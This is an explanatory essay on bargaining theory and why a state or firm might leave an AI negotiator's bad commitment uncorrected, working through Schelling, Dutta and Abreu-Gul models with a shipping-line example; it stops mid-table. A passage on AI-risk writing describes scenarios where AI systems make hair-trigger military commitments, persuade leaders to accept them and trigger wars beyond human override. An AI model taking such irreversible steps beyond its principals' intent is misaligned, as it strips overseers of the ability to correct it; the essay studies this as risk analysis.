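# Why states and firms might not revise an AI negotiator's commitments during a dispute

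## What it means to revise an AI negotiator, and why a principal might refuse

An AI negotiator is an AI system that makes offers, demands, threats or promises on behalf of a principal, which can be a state, a firm or a private person. Computer scientists study the general arrangement as a delegation game. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), human principals delegate to machine agents, such as virtual personal assistants or autonomous vehicles, which deal with one another on the humans' behalf. When the agents bargain, a better deal for one principal often means a worse deal for the other.

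An agent bargaining on a principal's behalf may ask for too much or reject an offer the principal would gladly have accepted. If the agent is an AI, the principal can change the software to correct a bad bargaining stance, much as it would fix a bug. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that a bargaining position has value because it is hard to abandon. If he was right, a principal that corrects its negotiator during a dispute may lose some of that value, and might prefer to leave a bad stance in place.

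### Four ways to revise an agent

Revision means any change the principal makes to what its agent will demand or accept. The four main ways to revise differ in speed and in how much the other side can see. In a hypothetical example, a shipping line uses an AI negotiator to settle handling fees with a port. The agent has orders to refuse anything above $40 a container, the port wants $46, and the ships are waiting offshore.

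The shipping line can give its AI agent new instructions. Such an agent typically works from a written brief in ordinary language, so changing the limit from $40 to $46 takes about a minute. The port doesn't see the edit, only that the agent refused $46 on Monday and accepted it on Tuesday.

Retraining changes the model that receives the brief. The developer gives the model examples of the bargaining it should do, or rewards it for the outcomes it should reach, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to match. This can take hours or weeks, and if the line rents its agent from another company, it needs that company's help. The port cannot watch this happen either. Retraining may also change how the agent behaves in other negotiations, and the other parties to those might notice.

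Replacing the negotiator with another system is quick if a substitute is ready and slow if the principal has to buy and test one. The change is harder to hide if the old system had a known vendor or a recognisable style.

An override leaves the agent unchanged. A manager phones the port and accepts $46, overruling the agent. No other method is faster or more obvious to the port. Other ports may still not hear about it if the terms are confidential.

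A principal can hardly overrule an AI negotiator in private, but it can often change the negotiator's instructions or incentives without the rival observing it, which economists call secret renegotiation. Because the change is hidden, the rival cannot hold it against the principal. But a rival who knows that the principal could rewrite the instructions at any moment also has less reason to believe them in the first place.

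### Schelling on the power to bind oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, focused on the part of negotiation where more for one side means less for the other, and set aside the part where the parties look for gains they can share. Within some range, any price is better for both sides than no deal, and both know it. At any price in that range, at least one side would have conceded more to save the deal, and the other side knows that too, so they can't settle on a price by logic alone.

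Schelling thought tactics stop them, in particular the tactic of giving up some of your own freedom to choose. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". This tactic is called commitment, which means taking a step that makes it impossible to depart later from a stated position, or leaves you worse off if you do. Credibility is the degree to which a rival believes that a stated position will hold. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to build modern game theory. They credited Schelling as the first to point out how important it is to be able or unable to make firm commitments.

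In Schelling's main example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying "I won't go higher" doesn't persuade the seller, who knows it is false. The buyer makes it true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, leaving him $2,000 worse off than if he had walked away. At $16,000 he gains $4,000. The seller can see all this and has to take $16,000 or keep the house.

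The forfeit on the bet has to be larger than what the buyer would gain by giving in. If it were only $1,000, the buyer would still come out $1,000 ahead at a price of $18,000, and a seller who knew this could hold out.

The plan also has a weakness, which Schelling himself pointed out. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refuses, in which case the third party collects nothing. The bet has then only moved the negotiation to a different person. It helps the buyer if that person is hard to reach or has no reason to give way.

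In a version of the example closer to AI, the buyer is an agent whose board of directors authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the agent gets that price, unless the seller has tied himself to a higher one in the same way. Schelling concluded from such cases that an agent strengthens a commitment when its instructions are difficult or impossible to change and the other side can see that they are. His extreme case is a messenger who carries an offer so far from home that nobody can reach him before time runs out.

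He also described using an agent whose incentives differ from the principal's. An insurance company can threaten to go to court over a car accident more convincingly than a private driver can, because the company has to consider its reputation in later accidents.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, worked out this second use with numbers. Two players, a principal and a rival, have two moves each, and the rival moves first. Schelling left the moves unnamed, but we can call the rival's moves "concede" and "press", and the principal's moves "stand firm" and "give way". A third party, the delegate, also receives a payoff from each outcome.

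| | Rival concedes | Rival presses |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's side stands firm | principal 5, rival 3, delegate 2 | principal 0, rival 2, delegate 1 |
| Principal's side gives way | principal 0, rival 4, delegate 1 | principal 1, rival 5, delegate 0 |

Suppose first that the principal answers in person. If the rival presses, the principal gets 1 by giving way and 0 by standing firm, so it gives way and the rival gets 5. If the rival concedes, the principal stands firm and the rival gets 3. The rival therefore presses, and the principal gets 1.

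Suppose the principal hands its move to the delegate. The delegate does better by standing firm whatever the rival does (2 instead of 1, or 1 instead of 0). The rival knows this, so it expects to get 3 by conceding or 2 by pressing. It concedes, and the principal gets 5. Even if the principal pays the delegate's 2 out of its own share, it keeps 3, which is still more than 1.

Schelling's condition was that the principal surrenders the move irreversibly. If the principal can freely dismiss its delegate, then once the rival presses, the principal will dismiss the delegate and give way, because that yields a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The rival expects this and presses from the start, so the principal gains nothing by delegating. But the principal can keep the power to revise and still gain from delegating if using that power reduces its payoff by more than 1. It will then leave the delegate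 in place even after the rival has pressed, and a rival who understands this will concede.

Schelling argued that a party that keeps the decision for itself can back out of its threat, and so has trouble making anyone believe the threat. His real examples included giving South Korean troops access to prisoner-of-war camps so that they could release prisoners on their own authority, and the proposal to give nuclear weapons to European governments, whose resolve an enemy might doubt less than America's.

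### Being unable to retreat, and finding retreat costly

Schelling's examples show two sources of commitment. One is inability, as with the agent who cannot pay more because his directors cannot meet. The other is a penalty, as with the buyer who can pay more but would lose his $5,000 bet. If a principal can retrain its AI negotiator, its commitment rests mainly on the penalty for backing down. The port knows that the shipping line can set one limit on Monday and another on Tuesday.

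A principal can't always revise its AI negotiator's commitments. Some disputes may end before anyone can step in, in which case the negotiator is like the messenger who is too far away to call back. A principal could also lock itself out on purpose, say by giving an outside custodian sole control of the negotiator's instructions during the talks. This has the same weakness as the bet, because both sides can ask the custodian for a release. Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to make such commitments. Most of the available ways are ambiguous or unreliable.

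The remaining reason for a principal to refuse is that it would lose something by retreating, and economists have built formal models of bargaining with this feature. A state or a firm usually stands to lose reputation. Schelling called the pledge of one's reputation a potent means of commitment and sometimes the only one. A union that deals with many plants can make its refusal believable by saying that a concession at one would hurt it at all the others, which an employer with a single plant cannot say. By this logic, a shipping line that uses the same AI negotiator with two hundred ports has the same reason to refuse as the union, perhaps a stronger one, since the ports might reasonably expect the same software to give in to the same pressure.

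A party can also stake its reputation with the rival itself by saying, in effect, that if it gave in today, the rival would expect it to give in next year. Unlike the bet, this pledge offers no release that anyone can buy, and that difference matters a lot for revision. Schelling noted that the rival cannot release the party even if it wants to, because the rival cannot convincingly promise to ignore what it has just learned.

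The pledge works only if both the opening position and the final outcome become public. Confidential contracts are common in business, so many AI negotiators may have less reputation at stake than their principals' public statements suggest.

Several kinds of loss fall under this heading, and it helps to keep them apart:

- A **credibility cost** is what a principal loses in present or later bargaining because others saw it revise a commitment.
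- An **audience cost** is the penalty that a leader's own public imposes for making a threat and not carrying it out.
- A **reputation for resolve** is the belief of others, based on past conduct, that a party will stand firm. It is the thing that a credibility cost damages.

In both the house example and the delegation game, a commitment persuades the rival only when the principal would lose more by retreating than it would gain. But a loss that large will also keep the principal from retreating if the rival doesn't concede. This is a problem because rivals sometimes hold out. Schelling gave two reasons. A party may commit to a position the other side can't meet. Or both may commit at once, like two people bargaining by post who have each signed a final offer before the other's letter arrives. The result is an impasse, in which the two sides fail to agree because they hold to incompatible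 demands.

At that point the commitment has lost its purpose, and Schelling observed that both parties would now like to undo it. They disagree about how, since different ways of undoing it lead to different deals. They also cannot ignore it if a party has really staked its reputation on it. Someone has to find a way to detach the reputation from the position, and Schelling thought the two sides might well fail to do this even though both want to.

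### The argument in five steps

An AI negotiator in an impasse is in exactly this spot, with the difference that its principal could fix the stance this afternoon. The argument that the principal will leave it alone goes like this:

1. *The agent's stance earns the principal something because rivals expect it to last.* Bargaining theory bears on this, and so do experiments in which people bargain through human delegates or programs.
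2. *Rivals would see a revision.* The evidence here concerns what principals disclose and what a rival can work out from a sudden change in an agent's offers.
3. *Rivals would read the revision as weakness.* Historians and political scientists have studied what happened to states that backed down, and survey researchers have asked people to judge leaders who did. Schelling's reason for expecting this reaction was that a concession can expose the earlier commitment as a fraud and make the rival sceptical of the next one, which is why he thought a party that concedes needs a good excuse.
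4. *The principal expects to lose more from that reading than it would gain by correcting the agent.* This depends on the stakes of the dispute and on how many similar negotiations lie ahead, so the best evidence comes from particular firms and governments.
5. *So the principal leaves its power to revise unused.* What bears on this conclusion is the record of organisations whose automated systems took up costly positions, and whether anyone stepped in.

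The middle steps multiply. Let *G* be what the principal gains by correcting the agent now, *s* the chance that rivals see the revision, *w* the chance that those who see it take it for weakness, and *L* the loss if they do. A principal that thinks only about money will leave the agent alone when

*s* × *w* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose that ending the standoff would save the shipping line $2 million, but a reputation for giving in would cost it $6 million in later contracts. If there is an 80% chance that other ports find out and a 50% chance that they then conclude the line gives in, the expected loss is $2.4 million. That is more than the saving, so the line keeps its stubborn agent. If the chance of discovery is 40% and everything else stays the same, the expected loss falls to $1.2 million and the line should revise the agent.

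The calculation also shows two ways a principal could intervene. It could keep revisions private, which lowers *s*, or it could lower *w* with an escape clause, a condition announced in advance under which it may change the commitment. But Schelling warned that any loophole the rival can see weakens the commitment from the start.

A principal may leave a bad negotiator unrevised for reasons unrelated to credibility. It may not have noticed the problem, or it may trust the agent's judgement over its own. An unrevised agent is therefore weak evidence for the argument unless something shows that the principal was worried about how a revision would look.

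### Where the argument appears in writing on AI

Writers on AI risk have come close to making this argument. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in March 2021 by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells stories about disasters that involve many AI systems and no single culprit. In one story, "Flash War", two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons. In one version, each country sets its system to retaliate automatically and totally against any attack. In the other, human officers watch the screens under public instructions to do the same. In both versions, one system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. Critch argued that replacing humans with machines makes little difference when each side relies on huge threats to deter the other. The officers' public instructions are also a textbook example of a Schelling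 commitment.

Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, was sceptical in the comments. He allowed that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with faithful AI advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. But he found it hard to believe that such stories could happen without AI systems badly failing their own principals.

Jesse Clifton, who works on conflict between AI systems, replied with a version in which nobody knowingly gambles. Leaders delegate military decisions to AI systems, wrongly believing that the systems are very good at making them. The systems make hair-trigger commitments, tell the leaders, and sincerely persuade them that this is the best strategy. Something then triggers the commitments, and either the war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene or they decide that continuing to delegate is their best option.

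In a reply under his name in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, Shulman mainly doubted that leaders would need to delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems, or that they would do so. He argued that an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction should also be decent at forecasting the danger. He granted that bargaining problems could still end in mutual destruction, but on average that outcome should not come as much of a surprise, because the AI would have told its principal the odds.

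This is a good objection, and it has some force outside nuclear war too. A competent AI negotiator would warn the shipping line that a $40 limit was likely to end in a standoff, so the line would have fewer bad stances to correct. But an impasse can still happen after a good forecast. A principal can take a tough position knowing that it has a one in ten chance of failing, because the gains in the other nine cases are large, and then see it fail. If Shulman is right that leaders would avoid irreversible delegation, they will still have the power to revise when that happens, and the credibility argument is about principals who have that power.

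Clifton was less confident than Shulman that leaders would judge their systems correctly. They might see an AI do well in many other fields and assume it was good at this one, and competition might push them to deploy it before anyone had checked. He pointed out that governments have delegated to overconfident military bureaucracies before. His most relevant point here is that leaders might be able to override their AI delegates once a war is under way but not want to.

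His reasons, however, were about fighting. Leaders might think the AI was better at waging the war, or events might move so quickly that stepping in would put them at a decisive disadvantage. He did not mention what the enemy would conclude from an override. Speed is a strong reason not to intervene in a war that lasts minutes, but a much weaker reason in a trade dispute that lasts months, because a minister has time to read the file and change the instructions. If principals also hold back in slow disputes, they must have another reason, and fear of looking weak is an obvious candidate.

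The link to commitment came a year later. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) asked why highly capable AI systems would end up in a costly conflict, one where some other outcome would have been better for everyone. In a companion post, Clifton and colleagues considered AI systems that try to do what their overseers intend but get into conflicts the overseers would not endorse. The natural remedy is for the AI to consult its overseers first, but the post lists cases where this fails. In one, which Schelling would have recognised, the overseers have delegated fully to the AI in order to commit themselves.

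That principal resembles the board that cannot meet, because it deliberately gave up its say in advance. The shipping line can still change the limit whenever it wants, and the port knows this, so the port's belief in the $40 limit depends entirely on what the line would lose by changing it.

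## Bargaining models in which retreat is possible but costly

Schelling argued mostly from examples. Since the 1980s, economists have turned his idea into formal models in which a bargainer can abandon a stated position but incurs a penalty for doing so. The models help to work out how large that penalty must be for the shipping line to keep a bad limit.

In most of these models, two parties claim shares of a fixed sum, which economists call the pie. If the claims add up to no more than the pie, each party gets what it claimed. If they add up to more, each party either holds firm or backs down. A party that backs down accepts what the other has left for it and bears an extra cost for retreating. If both hold firm, they reach an impasse.

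In *Commitment Tactics*, Muthoo (2009) calls this kind of position a partial commitment and illustrates it with a story from Schelling. Union officials want $2 and expect management to counter with $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade their members that the company can pay $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would come back with much less. The officials can still sign for $1.60, but they might lose their jobs if they do.

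### What it costs to give way

Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, makes the cost of backing down grow with the amount conceded. In the simplest version the two parties demand fractions *z1* and *z2* of a pie worth 1, and the demands exceed the pie by *d* = *z1* + *z2* − 1. If party 1 gives way while party 2 holds firm, party 1 gets

1 − *z2* − *k1* × *d*.

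The first part, 1 − *z2*, is the share of the pie left after party 2's demand. The penalty for each unit party 1 concedes is *k1*. If *k1* is 2 and party 1 concedes a tenth of the pie, it loses a further two tenths as a penalty.

In the port dispute, suppose the line could afford to pay at most $61 a container and the port could accept as little as $31, which leaves $30 to divide. With its $40 limit, the line's agent claims $21, or 0.7 of the pie. The port wants $46, so it claims $15, or 0.5. Together, the claims exceed the pie by $6, or 0.2. Suppose also that an impasse is worth $6 a container to each side, because both have some business elsewhere.

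If the port holds firm and the line revises its agent to accept $46, the line keeps $15 but incurs a credibility cost of $6 × *k*. As fractions of the pie, it gets 0.5 − 0.2*k* by revising and 0.2 by leaving the agent unchanged. So it revises only if *k* is below 1.5, or a credibility cost below $9 a container. The port would keep only $9, or 0.3 of the pie, by accepting $40, so it gives way only if its own *k* is below 0.5.

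| *k* (same for both sides) | Line's payoff if it alone gives way | Port's payoff if it alone gives way | Result when an impasse pays each side $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $13.50 | $7.50 | One side gives way, but the model doesn't settle which |
| 1 | $9 | $3 | The line gives way |
| 2 | $3 | −$3 | Impasse |

When *k* is 2, each side ends up with $6. Together they get $12 of the $30 they could have shared, or 0.4 of a pie worth 1. The line could end the standoff by editing its agent's brief, but that would cost it $3 a container.

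When *k* is 1, the side that asked for more gives way. The port's fairly modest demand leaves the line $15 to retreat to, while the line's demand leaves the port only $9. Dutta emphasizes this effect. How firmly a party is committed depends partly on its rival's demand, because a rival that offers almost nothing gives the party no reason to back down. An AI negotiator that opens with an extreme demand therefore makes it harder for the other side to concede.

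The line and the port don't meet in the middle because neither can count on the other to give way. In an earlier version of the model, two parties that both give way settle halfway, here at $43. With *k* at 2, the line would keep $18 and pay $6 for its $3 concession, leaving $12, twice what it would get in the impasse. The port would get $6, the same as in the impasse. But if the port expects the line to give way, it does better to hold out for the full $46 at no cost. The line can reason the same way about the port.

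### Why a principal would want revision to be costly

From inside the impasse, the line would obviously like its *k* to be lower. Before the talks begin, it would like the opposite.

In *Revocable Commitment and Sequential Bargaining*, Muthoo (1992) examined how the positions bargainers commit to relate to the cost of revoking them. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) proved that a bargainer's share of what is being divided rises with its own marginal cost of revoking, the cost of giving up a little more.

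Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, reached a similar result with a one-round game in which an impasse pays nothing. The agreement can fall anywhere within a range, and the two costs set the ends of the range:

*k2* / (1 + *k1*) ≤ *z2* / *z1* ≤ (1 + *k2*) / *k1*.

If *k* is 2 for both parties, party 1 gets between 40% and 60% of the pie. If party 1 alone raises its *k* to 8, it gets between 73% and 82%. Party 2 can see that party 1 would now rather accept an impasse than make almost any concession, so it asks for less at the start, and party 1 gets the better deal without having to back down.

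This gives the shipping line a reason to deliberately make revision damaging to itself. For example, it could tell all two hundred ports that it never changes its agent's limit during a dispute. Any later change would then embarrass it in front of them.

The other side can do the same, which removes much of the advantage. If both parties raise *k* from 2 to 8, party 1's share lies between 47% and 53%. Dutta's later article shows that when the costs become very high and both parties are equally patient, the split depends only on the ratio between the costs. A party with three times its rival's cost gets three quarters of the pie, and doubling both costs doesn't change the split. The two sides' gains cancel out, but both now find it harder to retreat if their demands clash.

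All of this assumes that each side knows the other's *k*. If the line would suffer badly from revising its agent but the port doesn't know this, the port has no reason to lower its demand, so the line still finds it hard to retreat but doesn't get a better deal.

### When an unused power does no harm

In the one-round game with known costs, no party ever incurs the cost of backing down. Dutta's proof is that a party expecting to give way after the demands clash could instead ask for less at the start, receive the same share and avoid the cost. So it asks for less, the demands are compatible, and the parties divide the whole pie.

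According to *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), the deal in several of these models is efficient when both sides know the costs and can choose whether to back down. None of the pie is wasted, and commitment usually changes only how it is divided.

Suppose the line has a *k* of 8, the port has a *k* of 2, and both know it. The line's agent claims 75% of the pie, the port claims 25%, and they sign that morning at $38.50. The line never uses its power to revise its agent's commitment, and it gets good terms partly because everyone knows that using that power would hurt the line.

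A researcher who counted how often principals overrule their AI negotiators would record zero both in this case and in the $12 impasse. To tell the two apart, the researcher would need to know whether the parties reached a deal, how long it took and what they lost while they waited.

Bargainers can delay agreement even when both sides know the costs. In Dutta's 2023 model, a failed round leads to another round with new demands. Bargainers who are used to each other settle at once because they see that a delay would leave both worse off. Strangers may make impossible demands for several rounds because each expects the other to. Dutta compares this to a ritual that might make sense in some wider setting but wastes money in the dispute at hand.

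The model limits how long a standoff can last. If *k* is 2 for both sides and each round of delay takes 10% off the value of a deal, the formula allows up to six failed rounds, by which time almost half the value is gone. If *k* is 8 for both, it allows up to fifteen, and about 80% of the value is gone. A standoff can continue only if neither side would gain by reducing its demand just enough to make the other give way. Higher costs make the other side harder to move, so longer standoffs become possible. An unused power to revise is therefore reassuring when the sides reach a deal quickly, but much less so when they take fifteen rounds.

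### When neither side knows what retreat will cost

A government that announces a tough demand may not know how angry voters would be if it later accepted less. Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, the first formal treatment of Schelling's tactic, includes this uncertainty. Each party makes its demand and then learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose.

Dutta's thesis restates the model in a simpler form. With probability *q*, a party's cost of retreating is larger than the entire pie, so it is stuck with its demand. Otherwise it can retreat at no cost. If *q* is 0.4, the game has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither party would want to change alone) in which each party demands 0.7 of the pie. With probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, both are stuck and the whole pie is lost.

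When both parties demand 0.7 of the pie, each expects to get 0.42 on average, less than the 0.5 it would get from an even split. But if one party expects the other to demand 0.7, it can guarantee itself only 0.3 by asking for what is left. So it also demands 0.7 and accepts the risk.

An agreement to each ask for half won't hold if *q* is below one half. The reason is easiest to see in a variant where both parties' costs of backing down become public before either decides whether to give way. Suppose *q* is 0.4, the first party asks for half, and the second asks for nearly everything. With probability 0.24, the second party is stuck and the first is free to back down, so the second gains almost half the pie. With probability 0.16, both are stuck and the second party loses the half it would have had. In the remaining cases, it can still get at least half. The second party therefore does better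 on average by asking for more than half.

This is harmful disuse. Each principal can still revise its agent's commitments, but finds out after the demands are public that doing so would be ruinous. Each therefore leaves its agent in place, and the parties lose everything they were bargaining over.

Dutta illustrates costs that emerge late with the dispute between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Neither side could be sure beforehand whom the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls then showed enormous support for Hazare. He now had far more to lose by retreating than the government did, and the government backed down. The dispute ended well because retreat turned out to be too costly for only one of the two sides.

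Uncertainty doesn't always lead to impasse. Dutta also studied costs of retreat that can take any value in a range, instead of being either zero or ruinous. If both parties face the same cost, and each observes it with a small error before deciding whether to concede, no impasse occurs in equilibrium. The party that demanded clearly more ends up conceding, so each wants to demand less than the other, which lowers the demands until they are compatible.

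When the parties have separate costs, they also reach agreement if high costs are likely enough. Dutta found an example, with low costs much more likely, in which both parties demand about 60% and an impasse is possible. For the distribution in that example, the chance that both parties are stuck works out to only about 1 in 100,000.

Whether a principal should worry therefore depends a lot on the kind of loss it faces. A prime minister who would either survive a retreat or lose office is close to the case in Crawford's model. A shipping line whose later contracts would get slightly worse with each dollar it concedes is closer to Dutta's, at least if the port can estimate the damage. If the port has no idea how large the damage would be, Crawford's model is probably the better guide for the shipping line too.

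### Commitments that end by chance or on a schedule

In the models so far, a party that can give way without too much loss chooses whether to do so. A 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen has no such choice. A party can pay a small amount to attempt a commitment, and chance determines whether the attempt succeeds. According to Dutta, both parties demand the entire pie, and disagreement always remains possible. A large demand is less risky in this model than in Dutta's own, because it doesn't make the rival any more likely to stand firm.

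This fits an AI negotiator that its principal might not reach in time. It fits less well when the principal can reach the agent and only has to decide whether changing a commitment is worth the embarrassment.

In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) model commitments that last through many rounds and lapse at random. A party whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. This leads to a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will concede first, and agreement comes late.

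Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, assumed that every commitment expires at the end of the round. They were thinking of delegates who leave the table after a failed session and get new guidelines from their principals. Under this rule the parties agree immediately. The party that makes the first offer has no reason to commit, since it can offer whatever the other side insists on, as long as doing so is better than waiting. The other side knows this and insists on as much as it can get. If each round of delay takes 10% off the value of a deal, and the talks could go on for very many rounds, the first party gets about 47% of the value and the other about 53%.

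This model would fit quite well if the shipping line rewrote its agent's limit before every weekly session and the port knew that it did. The port would then learn nothing about the line's resolve from a new limit, and the line could still take a firm stand within each session. Miettinen and Perea note that the waste would return if the parties expected their commitments to bind in later rounds.

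### When the agent's demand is a mistake

Each of these models assumes that a party chooses its demand sensibly, given what it knows, but an AI negotiator might not. Suppose the line wanted its agent to settle at $46 if necessary, and the $40 limit came from an error in training. The demands would still clash even if the port and the line knew each other's costs perfectly. A flawed agent can therefore produce a harmful impasse even where the models with known costs would predict a quick deal. The $6 error in the agent's limit loses the two sides $18 in total, because they get $12 from the impasse instead of $30 from a deal.

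As before, correcting the agent is worthwhile when the loss avoided exceeds the credibility cost. Accepting $46 would leave the line with $15 instead of $6, so the loss avoided is $9. In the earlier inequality, *s* × *w* × *L* > *G*, this $9 is *G*, and the credibility cost of $6 × *k* replaces the left-hand side. If *k* is 1, the line corrects the agent and comes out $3 ahead. If *k* is 2, the correction would cost $12, so the line leaves the mistake in place.

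Taken literally, the linear rule implies that bigger mistakes are harder to correct. Suppose the faulty limit were $34 instead of $40. Accepting the port's $46 would still save the line $9, but the line would concede $12 instead of $6, doubling its credibility cost. It would revise only if *k* were below 0.75. This seems wrong for very large errors. A port that receives an absurd offer would probably suspect a malfunction, and it might not think less of the line for fixing one. The rule is more believable for moderate mistakes, which look like ordinary toughness to the port.

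The line may also decide to revise if the same fault has caused standoffs at several ports. If one announced correction would end three of them, it would avoid a loss of $27 a container and could be worth making even at *k* = 2, provided the three ports don't each impose the full cost. The impasse may also get worse with time. At *k* = 2 the line gets $3 by giving way, so it will revise once the impasse is worth less than that. If waiting ships reduce the line's fallback by $1 a day, it holds out for three days and gives in on the fourth. So a principal that leaves its agent alone on Monday may step in by Friday, and a port that can count the waiting ships has a reason to wait.

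### What the models take as given

The results depend heavily on *k*, the cost of retreating, but the models mostly don't explain where that cost comes from. Tatur says in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that its exact nature is unimportant for the theory. It could come from reputation, a personal dislike of breaking one's word, or a contract. Dutta's examples are voters who punish a retreat, delegates whose employers penalise them for conceding, and loss of face.

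The penalty on delegates applies poorly to AI negotiators. Schelling's union official is believable because he might be fired for conceding. Software has no job to lose, and a principal that built a penalty for conceding into its agent could remove it. For an AI negotiator, most of *k* has to come from consequences for the principal, through its voters, its contracts or its reputation with other bargainers.

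The models also have to assume which kinds of retreat carry a penalty. In Dutta's 2023 model, a party incurs a penalty for accepting the rival's offer within a round, but not for opening the next round with a lower demand. Dutta defends this assumption with the example of the talks between Canada and the United States over Arctic waters from 1985 to 1988. Canada publicly claimed sovereignty over the waters, and its public then left the negotiators little room to compromise. In a later round they sidestepped the question of sovereignty, which was in effect a retreat from the earlier demand, but they did not face the same pressure.

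Other economists, among them Bahar Leventoglu and Ahmer Tarar, assume instead that a party is penalized for accepting any share smaller than its opening demand, however late it settles. If Dutta is right, a principal can often wait for the session to end and then change its AI negotiator's limit with little penalty. A port that keeps a record of every offer might penalize the change more heavily.

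Tatur's own model suggests that *k* may often be close to zero. In it, a commitment usually fails to bind, perhaps because the party can find an excuse. The two sides make slightly incompatible proposals and then almost always compromise. His motivating case is Greece in 2015. In May its prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no chance that the government would back down on pensions and labour. In July, in return for an €86 billion rescue package, he signed a preliminary agreement that included pension cuts and broke almost all of his announced red lines. Most observers had never expected them to hold.

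The same could happen to AI negotiators. If rivals come to regard a change of instructions as routine maintenance, *k* will be low, and principals will correct bad stances freely but gain little from tough ones. If rivals treat each change as a surrender, *k* will be high and some bad stances will stay in place. The models are consistent with either outcome, since *k* depends on what rivals notice and how they interpret it.

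## What a rival can see and infer when an agent is changed

Economists usually explain a loss of credibility by what the rival learns. When the shipping line changes its agent's limit, the port gets a better idea of what sort of company it is dealing with.

### One concession can expose a bluff

In the standard model of this kind, from Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), two parties divide a fixed sum, and each thinks there is some chance that the other is obstinate. An obstinate party always demands the same share and refuses anything less. Abreu and Gul call this irrational, but a firm that had lost the power to change its agent would behave the same way. A flexible party would rather concede than wait forever, but it can copy an obstinate party's demand and hope that the other side concedes first.

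A flexible party can no longer pretend to be obstinate once it asks for less, because an obstinate party never does that. Abreu and Gul proved that if the two sides can make offers in quick succession, a party that has revealed its flexibility accepts the other's full demand almost immediately. It does so because the other side might still be obstinate and, if it isn't, gains by continuing to pretend. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, writes that revealing one's flexibility "basically means admitting defeat". On this account, the shipping line can't raise its limit from $40 to $43 and then hold firm at $43.

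The dispute then becomes a contest of waiting. In the port dispute, suppose that each day of delay takes 1% off the value of a deal, and ignore the $6 that each side could earn elsewhere. The port could accept $40 today and keep $9 a container. Waiting a day costs it 9 cents, and it gains $6 if the line gives way, so it will wait if the chance of that is at least 1.5% a day. The line could accept $46 and keep $15. Waiting a day costs it 15 cents, so it will wait if the chance that the port gives way is at least 2.5% a day. In equilibrium, each side gives way at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and accepting, which is 1.5% a day for the line and 2.5% for the port.

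Each day without a concession makes both sides look more obstinate, since a flexible party might have given up by then. Suppose each side starts with a 10% chance of being obstinate. At these rates, the line would become certain that the port is obstinate after about 92 days, while the port would need about 154 days to become certain about the line. But a flexible line would concede once it was certain that the port would never yield. Both sides therefore have to reach certainty on the same day. For that to happen, there must be a 60% chance that the line, which gives way more slowly, concedes immediately.

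The line can expect $15 a container from this contest. If the port had started out 50% sure that the line was obstinate, the port would be under pressure to concede instead of the line. It would concede at once with a probability of 68%, and a flexible line could expect about $19.10 a container. The stronger reputation for obstinacy is worth about $4.10 a container, and the line might lose it by backing down elsewhere.

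Abreu and Gul assume that obstinate parties exist and don't explain where they come from. They discuss a variant by the economist Shinsuke Kambe that is closer to the situation of an AI negotiator. In Kambe's version, bargainers choose their demands freely and then, with a known probability, get stuck with them. Similarly, a principal might set a limit for good reasons and then find that nobody in the company has the authority to change it. When the chance of getting stuck is small, Kambe's results are similar to Abreu and Gul's, as long as their model includes a wide enough range of obstinate demands.

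The result depends on how rivals think obstinate parties behave. Abreu and Gul mention an example in which obstinate parties demand a certain share but will accept 80% of it. A rival might then offer the 80%. An obstinate party would accept, so a flexible one that refused in the hope of doing better would reveal that it was flexible. If ports believe that even the toughest lines let their agents concede a little, a small concession needn't reveal that a line is flexible.

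### What a change of agent reveals

In Abreu and Gul's model, one concession completely destroys a reputation for never giving in. A change to an AI negotiator is usually weaker evidence of willingness to concede, because a company that would never give in might also change its agent, for example when the agent's supplier releases a new version or an engineer finds a security fault.

A principal is firm here if it would hold its position throughout a dispute, and flexible if it wouldn't. Suppose the port thinks the line is equally likely to be firm or flexible, and that firm principals change their agents during 10% of disputes and flexible ones during 60%. Out of 100 firm lines and 100 flexible ones, 10 firm lines and 60 flexible lines will make a change. When the port sees a change, its belief that the line is firm therefore falls from 50% to 10 in 70, or about 14%.

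Suppose routine updates are common, so that firm principals change their agents in 50% of disputes. A port that sees a change is then dealing with one of 110 lines, 50 of which are firm. Its belief that the line is firm falls only to about 45%.

Routine updates also make an unchanged agent weaker evidence that a line is firm. When firm lines rarely change their agents, 90 firm lines and 40 flexible lines keep the same agent, so a port that sees no change becomes 69% sure that the line is firm. When updates are common, 50 firm lines and 40 flexible lines keep the same agent, and the port becomes only 56% sure.

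The waiting contest gives a rough idea of what these beliefs are worth. The last column below shows what a flexible line could expect per container at the next port, if that port has the same beliefs, both sides make the same demands as before, and the port itself has a 10% chance of being obstinate.

| How often firm principals change their agents | What ports see | Belief that the line is firm | Line's expected gain at the next port |
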